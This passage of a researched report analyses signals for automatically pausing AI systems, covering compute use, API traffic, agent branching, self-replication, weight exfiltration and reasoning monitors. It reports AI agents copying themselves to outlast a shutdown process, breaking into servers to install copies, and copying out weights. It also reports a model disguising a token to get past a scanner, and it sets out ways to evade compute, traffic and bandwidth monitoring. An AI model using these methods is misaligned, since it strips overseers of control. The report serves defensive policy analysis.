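The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips and found that an operator could hide work worth at least 41 per cent and at most 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The upper limit can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a simpler number format, which the chip processes twice as fast. Under the strictest checks, which include repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent. The job in the example above would take 1 per cent of capacity.

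### How someone could spoof the signal

An operator can spread work over accounts, providers or time so that no single reading looks unusual. A customer who divides a training run among several cloud companies may stay below the reporting threshold at each one. Rahman and Tajdari point out that catching this depends on every provider recognising training on its own machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives job size a low rating as a test because an operator can break a large job into smaller ones that look harmless.

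A company can disguise the work itself, but doing so slows training or takes more computing. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In the site-meter study, the best disguise required 93 per cent more computing to train a small model equally well. The slowdown and extra computing would discourage a company in a close race but would matter less to one with idle chips. Nobody has measured either effect for a very large model.

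An operator might find it easier to falsify the readings, because chip counters reach the monitor through software that the operator controls. The operator could report invented values or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold only if the hardware protects the counters against tampering. An outside power meter avoids that problem, but large batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out training's rhythmic power draw without slowing the training. A site may install such batteries innocently, to protect the electricity grid from sudden swings in demand. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

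Anyone with the money to rent enough chips could also fake a warning signal by using them in sudden bursts, which might force a pause on a competitor that shares the same data centre.

### The Pause Button proposal and RAND's call for tracking

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a certain size. Its main trigger signal is a count of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a calculation. The paper mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second as a possible limit on a cluster's capacity. A cluster running at that limit would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours, so a billing alert that came a day late would leave about four hours to act.

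The proposal therefore moves the counting into the chips. In the most secure version, a tamper-proof enclosure would hold each chip and a small supervising processor. This processor would count operations and attach a running total to each result it passed on, so the totals could be added up across a training run. If the run was about to exceed its limit, the hardware would halt it automatically. Such enclosures are still several years of research away.

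A simpler form could be ready within a year. A chip's built-in software would stop or severely slow the chip after a fixed number of operations, until an authority renewed its licence. Well-funded operators might be able to tamper with that software or forge a licence.

Other measurements would support the count. Cloud companies would verify the identity of large customers, record their planned use and log their actual use. Automated checks would flag a chip reporting from an unexpected region, or a project using more computing hours than declared. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider memory speed and the speed of links between chips too complex and variable to trigger a pause, but they would use both in later investigations.

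An operation count does well on two of the four tests for a signal, because it is precise and raises the alarm before the training run is complete. Spoofing is a greater problem, because an operator could split one run into several that each stay under the ceiling. Limiting the links between chips would make such splitting harder, but the proposal cites research in which Google DeepMind trained comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

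The chips would rarely miscount operations, but many training runs above the ceiling could be harmless, so the number of false alarms depends on whether exceeding the ceiling itself counts as an emergency. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept operation counts as an indirect measure of risk because tests of a model's abilities can overlook dangers that nobody has thought of. They also expect algorithms to become more efficient, so an expert panel would have to revise the ceiling regularly. The ceiling applies only to training, so it would not stop a finished model that escaped its operator's control.

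In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments improve information sharing, "including the tracking of compute resources". They present this as part of detecting threats and do not tie it to an automatic pause. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. Tracking could give governments a record of normal use, but somebody would still have to decide which departures from it justify a pause.

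## API traffic and the number of active agents

A busy chip may be serving one runaway agent or thousands of ordinary customers. Companies that sell access to models can more easily tell which, because they record each request and the account that sent it. Website operators can also observe the visits that agents and other software make to their pages.

### What providers and websites can count

| Quantity | What it measures | Who can count it |
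|---|---|---|
| Requests | Calls that other software makes to a model | The API provider |
| Tokens | Short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes | The API provider |
| New accounts | Sign-ups in a given period | The API provider |
| Tool calls | Each use of a tool by an agent, such as a web search | Whoever runs the agent's software |
| Concurrent agents | Agents running at the same moment | The platform that hosts them |
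| Agents started by other agents | Growth without a new human request | The platform, if it records which agent started which |
| Automated web traffic | Page visits and downloads by software | Websites and network companies |

Google publishes its token count every quarter. Its API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). OpenAI's API was processing more than 15 billion a minute in March (The Stack). Counts of agents are harder to find. Google's chief executive gave figures for tokens, developers and users in his review of the second quarter, but none for running agents (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

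To count agents, a platform has to give each one its own identity, because ten copies working under one account can otherwise look like a single busy agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend identifiers for individual agents and a log of every handoff between them. A count of active agents also misses those that are waiting between sessions. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, listed the 143 tools available to one commercial coding agent and found five that let it schedule its own future sessions.

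The best public data on automated web traffic comes from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites. PPC Land reported from Cloudflare's data that software made 57.4 per cent of requests for web pages in early June 2026. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) also used Cloudflare data, but it measured software's share of all web requests, including those for images and other files, and put it at 35.5 per cent for the third quarter. Much of this automated traffic comes from sources other than agents, such as search engines and programs that collect training data. Agents are the fastest-growing part, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026).

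### Why a total is a weak signal

Google's API handled 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, and over the next four quarters the figure rose to 10, 16, 22 and almost 32 billion. It doubled about every five and a half months. If a regulator had set a ceiling in autumn 2025 at twice the level at the time, Google would have exceeded it within two quarters through ordinary sales growth.

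A ceiling that rises with expected growth depends on the forecast. Google's traffic grew by roughly 40 to 60 per cent a quarter, so in the fastest quarter it would have exceeded a forecast based on 40 per cent growth by about 14 per cent. In March 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that software would generate more web traffic than people in 2027, but it did so by June 2026. A trigger set to go off when software made half of all page requests would have gone off then, even though there was no emergency.

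Bots' percentage share of traffic also becomes less sensitive to growth in bot traffic as it approaches 100. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reports a forecast that bots could generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people. Bots would then account for 99.90 per cent of traffic, and doubling bot traffic would raise that share only to 99.95 per cent.

A fixed ceiling also can't account for daily and weekly cycles. It has to be higher than the weekday peak, so if traffic at night is half as heavy, activity can double at 3 a.m. without setting off an alarm. Comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks would account for these cycles but not for irregular events. New models bring sudden demand, as Moonshot AI's did in July, and Google's search engine had its busiest period ever during the 2026 football World Cup.

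As with a cluster's computing use, a large runaway job would barely change total API traffic. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that the heaviest user at OpenAI goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. That is about 2.3 million a minute, or 0.015 per cent of the traffic OpenAI's API handled in March.

### Ceilings, growth limits and ratios

A fixed ceiling is more useful for a single account than for a whole service, because one customer's normal use is easier to establish. It catches a sudden jump in a small customer's use, such as when a thief uses a stolen account. Each customer needs its own ceiling, because legitimate use varies widely. Pichai said that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, an average of at least 1.9 million a minute. A ceiling high enough for them would be too high to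 catch a jump in a small business's use.

A growth-rate limit compares current traffic with recent traffic, so it doesn't go out of date as the service expands. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes one that the company has used for a faster, more expensive type of API access, called Priority processing until July 2026. If a customer's tokens per minute rose too quickly, OpenAI could move the extra traffic to its standard service. This small slowdown is automatic and requires no judgement about why traffic has risen.

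Growth limits detect surges but miss steady increases that stay within the limit, and these compound. A limit of 10 per cent an hour allows traffic to grow almost tenfold in a day. A second limit on daily growth would detect this. Growth limits also need a minimum size, because an increase from two agents to six triples the total but is rarely an emergency. Once a surge has levelled off, the growth rate returns to zero even if all the new agents are still running.

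The number of agent actions per human instruction can distinguish runaway activity from popularity. When a product launch brings in a million new users, instructions and actions both increase, so the ratio may hardly change. If agents start creating work for themselves, the ratio rises. An average over the whole service can hide this, however. If a million instructions lead to 20 actions each and one more leads to 100,000, the average rises by only 0.5 per cent, although that one task has 5,000 times the normal number of actions. The operator would therefore need to calculate the ratio for each task.

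If a high ratio of agent actions to human instructions triggered a pause, long legitimate tasks would cause false alarms, and these would become more common as people trust agents with bigger jobs. Human instructions are also hard to count, because a scheduled session has no new instruction and a message from one agent to another may look like one from a person. Tool calls are a poor measure of actions, since an agent can put a hundred operations into a script and run it with a single call.

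### When agents start other agents

The branching ratio is the average number of further agents that each agent starts. Takashita treats it as the product of two numbers:

branching ratio = attempts per agent × share of attempts approved

If each agent starts fewer than one other on average, each generation tends to be smaller than the last, and new launches eventually stop. At an average of 0.5, one agent leads to an average of two in total, including itself, and at 0.9 it leads to ten. Above one, the total can grow without limit. If each agent tries to start eight others, the average exceeds one when the platform approves more than one attempt in eight, so a reviewer who refused 85 per cent of requests would still allow a surge.

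Takashita simulated this with eight attempts per agent and counted a family as escaped when it reached 100,000 agents. No family escaped at a ratio of 0.9, while 21 per cent did at 1.1. The other families at 1.1 died out because too few of their first members started any agents, so an operator who tested such a system once would probably see nothing wrong. The simulation assumes that every agent behaves alike and that each approval is independent. In practice, the ratio could be lower if agents have less work to pass on in each generation, or higher if they all respond to the same fault.

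Existing agents can also set off a cascade by prompting one another. If each message triggers more than one further message on average, traffic multiplies while the number of agents stays the same. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends monitoring the branching factor under stress, along with the shared files and memory through which agents influence each other.

Some cascades would barely show up in counts of agents or messages. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event in 2025. One of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a list of 93 contacts. A second agent created an empty file with the list's name in a shared folder, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly corrected them. The error spread through the file, without new agents or a burst of messages.

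### Growth between two readings

How often an operator has to count agents depends on how fast they can multiply. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes, starts its successors and stops. Then

doubling time = 10 minutes × ln(2) / ln(branching ratio)

The threshold is 1,000 running agents. In the worst case, the operator takes a reading just before the number gets there and has to wait for the next one. By then, this many agents are running:

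| Branching ratio | Doubling time | Reading every minute | Reading every 10 minutes | Reading every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 73 minutes | 1,010 | 1,100 | 1,770 |
| 1.5 | 17 minutes | 1,040 | 1,500 | 11,400 |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 1,070 | 2,000 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 6.3 minutes | 1,120 | 3,000 | 729,000 |

Hourly readings are frequent enough for the slowest surge but far too infrequent for the fastest. The operator has to take readings at least once per doubling time to ensure that the number of active agents no more than doubles between them. Stopping the agents takes additional time, during which they continue to multiply.

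At a branching ratio of 2, lowering the threshold from 1,000 agents to 100 brings the alarm forward by only 33 minutes. In Takashita's simulations with a ratio of 3, families that escaped took a median of 11 generations to reach 100,000 agents, which would be less than two hours if each generation took ten minutes. A surge may run out of money or computing capacity first, but that can also harm other users. Agent activity caused a service outage on 4 July 2026.

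### Caps that need no system-wide alarm

Reid and colleagues propose that platforms cap how many sub-agents can run at once, how often they can call an API and how many resources they can use. They also recommend limits on how long agents can run, and a shutdown command that passes from each agent to all those it has started. These measures are meant for cases where someone stops a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running unnoticed. The report suggests no values for the caps.

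A platform can stop a surge at its source by capping how many agents each customer runs at once. If the cap is 100, a customer's 101st agent can't start until another finishes. The platform can enforce the cap without data from other companies, a forecast of total traffic or a definition of an emergency. If the surge was harmless, the cap slows that customer's job without interrupting service for anyone else.

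A cap on concurrent agents still allows a lot of activity over time. If the cap is 100 and each agent runs for ten minutes, 14,400 agents can run in a day. A limit on total agent starts is stricter. Takashita found that a budget of 4,096 starts contained every simulated family with a branching ratio of 2, while 90 per cent escaped without it. This follows from arithmetic, since a family with 4,096 starts cannot reach 100,000 agents, and it doesn't show that 4,096 agents would be harmless. The whole family has to share one budget, because the total would have no limit if every new agent received its own.

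Time limits lower the branching ratio. An agent that starts three others at an even pace over three hours has a ratio of 3. If the platform stops each agent after 30 minutes, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the number of active agents eventually drops to zero. The limit would also interrupt legitimate tasks that take longer than 30 minutes, unless the agent can save its work and request an extension.

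The platform has to enforce these caps itself, because removing tools from an agent's list may not be enough. In the coding agent Takashita examined, the command line could replace the missing tools for five of ten types of action, including starting a program and reaching the network. It could not start another agent, because that required a credential the command line lacked. This was one session with one product, but it suggests that platforms could limit the number of agents by controlling the credentials needed to start them. Such a cap does not affect models that people run outside any API.

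Caps on individual customers can still allow a large total, since 1,000 customers with 100 agents each can run 100,000 agents between them. *The CASE Framework* proposes dividing networks of agents into isolated cells, so that a cascade can't spread beyond the cell where it began. A provider could also count how many customers reach their caps in the same hour. A sudden rise across unrelated accounts might justify a wider alarm, although it's routine for a single customer to reach its cap.

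### Hidden activity and forced pauses

A user can hide agents in the same way as training runs, by spreading the work over many accounts. OpenAI's heaviest user consumes 100 billion tokens a month. Split among 1,000 accounts, that would average about 2,300 tokens a minute each, which is unremarkable for a business. A provider can check its own accounts for shared payment details, shared network addresses or near-identical prompts. Counting new accounts would reveal a thousand sign-ups in one afternoon but miss accounts that someone had opened gradually or stolen. On the web, an agent that imitates an ordinary browser may pass for a person.

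An attacker could also fake a surge, at a cost that depends on the size of the service. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, doubling Google's API traffic would cost about $32,000 a minute, and Google would probably refuse most of the requests. Doubling the traffic of a service that handles 10 million tokens a minute would cost $10 a minute. An attacker with stolen accounts would pay nothing, and one who waited for a launch or a busy weekday could add less traffic, because ordinary customers would supply most of the surge.

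Automated web traffic is even easier to inflate, because visiting a public page usually costs nothing. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a website with requests until it can no longer respond. An automatic pause based on traffic would make such attacks easier, since the attacker would only need to reach the pause threshold, which may be far below what the servers can handle. Counting only requests from paying, verified accounts would make it more expensive to force a pause. Limits on each account would offer better protection, because an attacker who exceeded them would mainly pause their own access.

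## Signs that a model is copying itself or leaving its environment

A count of active agents does not reveal whether they are still where their operator put them, or whether someone has moved the model behind them. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They fill ordinary computer files, and anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model. People use "self-replication" and "escape" for several different events, which leave different traces:

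| Event | Main trace | Who can see it | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting more copies of a running service | New instances in the cluster's records | The cluster's operator | Rising demand, software updates |
| Copying the weights | A large outbound transfer of data | Whoever runs the storage and the network | Backups, moving a model to another data centre |
| Getting past network limits | Connections to unexpected addresses | Whoever runs the firewall | Wrong settings, newly installed software |
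| Running on machines the developer does not control | Logins with new or stolen credentials, a new model server, busy chips | The owner of those machines | Someone installing a public model |

Any of these events can happen without the others. An agent can start ten more instances without leaving its own cluster, and a thief can copy the weights while every agent behaves normally. A developer can watch for the first three events on its own systems, but the fourth happens elsewhere, so a developer that misses the departure may get no later signal.

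### Extra copies inside one cluster

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has run two experiments on agents that start copies of their own service. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-replication broadly, as installing a complete working copy on other machines or clusters without human supervision. In its narrower experiment, agents running on Kubernetes, a common system for managing software on a cluster, had to keep a service from becoming overloaded, and nobody told them to copy themselves. The report rated most models as safe for routine use with monitoring, but some reasoning models as needing stronger safeguards.

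The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a threat of termination. An automated process kept shutting down instances of the agent's service. The agent's instructions were to keep the service continuously available and to take "appropriate measures" if the number of instances fell. Adding instances to the existing deployment (a group that Kubernetes manages together) helped only briefly, because the process removed them too. The agent could escape the process only by creating a separate deployment.

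Of 21 model variants, 18 started extra instances in at least some runs, and 11 sometimes exceeded three instances. Only seven completed the move to a separate deployment in any run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 per cent of runs without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 40 per cent but exceeded three instances in 90 per cent. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a new deployment, detected that the old one was still shrinking, and created another that it did not need.

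These agents had an operations manual and permission to start instances. Extra copies were a reasonable way to do the job, and a human administrator with the same instructions might have typed the same commands. In runs with closed models such as Claude, the researchers did not have the weights, so only the software that sends requests to the model was copied. The experiment showed uncontrolled growth in instances, which an operator can count, but no theft of weights, and no copies left the cluster.

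### Copying onto other machines

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) split replication into smaller skills. It tested five models on 201 tasks in four areas: obtaining money or computing power, getting hold of model weights, installing a model on new machines, and staying there. No agent had to carry out the whole sequence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 task families, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

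Air and colleagues then tested the sequence from break-in to working copy. They told each agent to break into a named server and install a model there. The server had one simple weakness, no defences, and suitable chips. An intruder who got in would find its login details. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successes, excluding refusals |
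|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Some models often refused, with Qwen3.5-122B declining 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 declining 46 of 82. Progress between versions was fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 2 of 36 runs. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, and from there to Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

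The agents did not have to find their targets. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the open internet would be finding servers with suitable chips and exploitable flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that did have to find its targets, though only within an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. In 15 seven-day runs, the program spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defences.

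The two studies suggest very different copying speeds. Air and colleagues' agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each copy once they had a target, while Guan and colleagues' program took a week to reach about 20 machines. Even a week is shorter than the median of ten days that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion.

Copies may also spread to much cheaper hardware. For Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman tested small models on household devices such as Android TV boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another test, the larger model GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they had left the devices' debugging connection without a password (Saxton,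 *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026). GLM-5.2 was also spreading an 8-billion-parameter model instead of itself, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expect that small models could match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026. Such a replicator might take days to double in number, but it would have no central point where someone could shut it off.

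Outside replication experiments, most evidence concerns network limits. Alibaba's ROME agent set off firewall alerts during training, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to late 2025, although measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

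### Alarms on quantity and on authorisation

Ordinary cloud software creates copies all day. Kubernetes can start instances when demand rises, restart those that crash, and replace every instance when engineers update the software. A service with 200 instances that receives one update a day would create at least 200 new copies daily without growing. An alarm set at 50 new instances an hour could go off at every update. Raising the threshold to 300 would avoid this, but the alarm would then miss every case in the commands that Liu and colleagues published, since the largest request was for 11 instances.

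An authorisation alarm extends the list of approved jobs to instances, connections and logins, so a single unapproved copy triggers it. The list has to be specific. Liu and colleagues' agents had permission to create deployments, so checking their permissions would have found nothing wrong. The operator would need to match each deployment to a person's request or an approved scaling rule. The deployments' names would not help much, because the agents chose ordinary ones such as "replica-1-high-availability".

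Authorisation is easier to check for network connections. Guan and colleagues blocked all traffic leaving their virtual machines unless a rule allowed it. Under such a policy, a forbidden connection fails immediately, and the attempt can trigger a pause of the agent that made it. Incorrect settings or software trying to download an update would cause false alarms, but each would pause only one agent.

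The agent must not be able to change the sensor, because a trigger based on logs that the agent can edit would be easy to spoof. Guan and colleagues' program sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, in some cases to get around local security controls. They had therefore put their limits in the hypervisor, the software layer beneath the virtual machines, which the program could not access.

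Experts disagree about how easy it would be to notice a model's weights being copied. Cybersecurity specialists quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine where people work with AI, and that their agents used several different transfer methods. How noticeable the copying is probably depends on the network. In an accountant's office, an alarm based on the amount of data moved might be enough. At an AI company, engineers move weights between machines all the time, so the alarm has to focus on the few routes out of the company.

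### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weights are large, and a cap on outbound bandwidth turns their size into time:

transfer time = size in bits / speed in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Over a link capped at 100 megabits a second, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Smaller models and faster links leave much less time:

| Weights | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 10 gigabits a second |
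|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 119 gigabytes (Qwen3.5-122B) | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |
| 768 megabytes (a compressed 1-billion-parameter model that Saxton ran at home) | 61 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

To stop a transfer, the operator must detect it and cut the link before it finishes. Some cloud billing data arrives a day later, which is too late even for a terabyte sent at 100 megabits a second, since that takes about 22 hours. Suppose an alarm goes off after 50 gigabytes of unexplained outbound data. At 100 megabits a second, it goes off after 67 minutes and leaves about 21 hours before the full terabyte is sent, enough for a person to investigate before deciding. At 10 gigabits a second, it goes off after 40 seconds and leaves less than 13 minutes, so the link would probably have to close automatically.

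In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, it announced that it had begun to limit outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its model weights. It called the controls preliminary and said its security systems could block suspicious traffic when bandwidth use was unusual. This is close to an automatic pause, but of a data link rather than a model. If the link carries only internal data, a false alarm may only delay a backup, which justifies a low threshold for blocking traffic.

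A link that also carries answers to customers is harder to cap. At about four bytes of text per token, 100 megabits a second can carry roughly 190 million tokens a minute. OpenAI's traffic in March was over 15 billion tokens a minute, including input. If only a tenth of that was output, the answers alone would need about eight times the capped bandwidth. A large provider would have to cap many groups of machines separately and add up the outbound data across all of them. Without that total, someone with access to ten groups could take a tenth of the weights from each and have a full copy in 2.2 hours.

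Someone could also shrink the transfer by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This reduces a terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which would take under six hours to send at the capped speed, although the model may perform worse. If the 50-gigabyte count reset every day, someone could send the full terabyte in about three weeks by staying just below that limit. A cumulative test such as CUSUM would catch this if the forecast of normal traffic was accurate. Limits on network traffic would not detect someone carrying the weights out on a disk.

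Slow network links may stop some agents from copying themselves even if no alarm goes off. In Air and colleagues' experiment, transfer timeouts were one of the two usual reasons agents failed at the copying stage. More capable agents would presumably be better at resuming an interrupted transfer.

### Weights that anyone can download

An outbound-data alarm protects only secret weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the files for download. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent fetched the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested this. The original machine then sends out very little data, and the new machine's download is much like any other user's.

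The developer of an open-weight model has no running service to pause either. Guan and colleagues' program used a public model on machines it had taken over, so no AI company could refuse or limit its requests. The owners of those machines could still detect network scans, unfamiliar logins, and unexplained chip activity. Each owner could set a trigger to disconnect an affected machine, but that would stop only one copy. Other copies could break in again if the owner reconnected the machine without fixing the flaw.

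Some agents can spread without moving any weights. The Alignment Forum essay *personality self replicators* points out that an agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw consists of a few text files and relies on an outside model for its reasoning. Copying the files is enough to copy the agent. The files would be far too small to trigger an alarm on large data transfers, but each copy must still send requests to a model, and a commercial provider could block accounts that send near-identical prompts.

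*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) demonstrates another way for a model to copy itself, mostly using tiny models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. The model writes out a program that trains a new model to write the same program. A monitor would see a short text and a training run, but no transfer of weights. The method is much less practical for a large model, because a copy with all its abilities would have to learn everything the original had learned.

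## Alerts from automated monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions

Most advanced models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before acting or answering. This text often shows why an agent took an action, such as contacting an unfamiliar address, which a record of network connections can't show. A second AI model can monitor the text alongside the commands the agent runs. AI companies, governments and outside organisations already use such monitors, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An alert from a monitor could arrive before any harm occurs, identify the agent involved and describe what was wrong.

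### What a monitor can read

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a model that works alone for long periods. The model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them only when its program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner.

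Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a filter that checked commands one at a time might have missed the attempt. But the model had written, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) claims more generally that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

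After this and similar incidents, OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. This is already an automatic pause, though it stops only one session inside one company. A false alarm causes little more than a short interruption, so the monitor can act on fairly weak evidence. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

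A monitor can also use the model's internal activity. To produce each token, a model calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe, or activation classifier, converts them into a score for a particular type of behaviour. In the simplest design, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here the a's are activations, and researchers obtain the weights w by training the probe on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time.

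### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a system that combines these methods. Probes check every token a model generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing at each stage. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's October post on detecting misalignment lists four automated layers that come before people respond: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

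Checking every token makes several layers of review almost unavoidable. If a company's agents generate a billion tokens a day and the probes give a false alarm on one token in a million, the probes produce 1,000 false alarms a day. If an automated reviewer dismisses 95 per cent of them and an automated investigator dismisses 95 per cent of the rest, only two or three a day reach a person.

The extra stages also miss some real cases. If each of the three stages passes on 90 per cent of the real cases it receives, about 73 per cent reach a person. Both results assume that the stages make independent mistakes. A harmless activity that every stage flags would cause many more false alarms than calculated.

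OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference (running a model to generate output) it covers, although this varies widely between workloads. If agents occupied 10,000 chips, monitoring them would take about 2,000 more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. A company that skipped monitoring could use those chips for research or sales, which is an argument for imposing the same requirement on competitors.

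### Which activity the monitors cover

OpenAI expanded its coverage during 2026. Much of the August rule concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, rewarding successful attempts.

| Description published | What the monitoring covered | When it raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Internal coding agents | Review within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction |
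| July 2026 | A long-running model in limited internal use | During the session |
| August 2026 | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all inference with Astra that involved tools | Target of 30 minutes after the system first surfaced the activity |

Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and left out some other work with tools.

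A monitor detects nothing in activity it does not cover. If emergencies are equally likely everywhere, then

share of emergencies caught = share of activity covered × detection rate

A monitoring system with 80 per cent coverage and a 90 per cent detection rate would catch 72 per cent of emergencies. It would catch fewer if an agent could move its work to an unmonitored machine. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the July attack on Hugging Face, but Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the system was not running on those agents.

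### How quickly an alert arrives

The 30-minute periods in the March and August figures start at different points. IT Brief UK reports that the March system reviewed an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. An agent that works for days could therefore do a lot of damage before its review began. The August period starts when the system surfaces the activity, which can happen while the agent is still working. It doesn't include the time before a probe reacts.

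Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. If every stage takes its full time, the activity stops just over an hour after the first flag. The long-running model once took about an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment and post its results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, so an early alert could have given someone time to intervene. But a terabyte of weights can leave over a 10-gigabit link in 13 minutes, and a pause after an hour would come far too late to stop it.

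Letting a probe intervene without waiting for staff would remove most of this delay. OpenAI does this when serving GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, using activation classifiers to detect activity in sensitive domains. The model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. They also block some legitimate requests, but users can easily retry these on a less capable model. This makes false alarms less disruptive, which justifies a lower threshold for intervening. An outside authority could similarly require a switch to a weaker model when an alert first occurs, and a full stop only if the alarm continued.

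### What the companies have measured

OpenAI tested its July monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the long-running model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. The company did not publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for this test. The model may also have behaved differently in the replays, since its actions vary from run to run.

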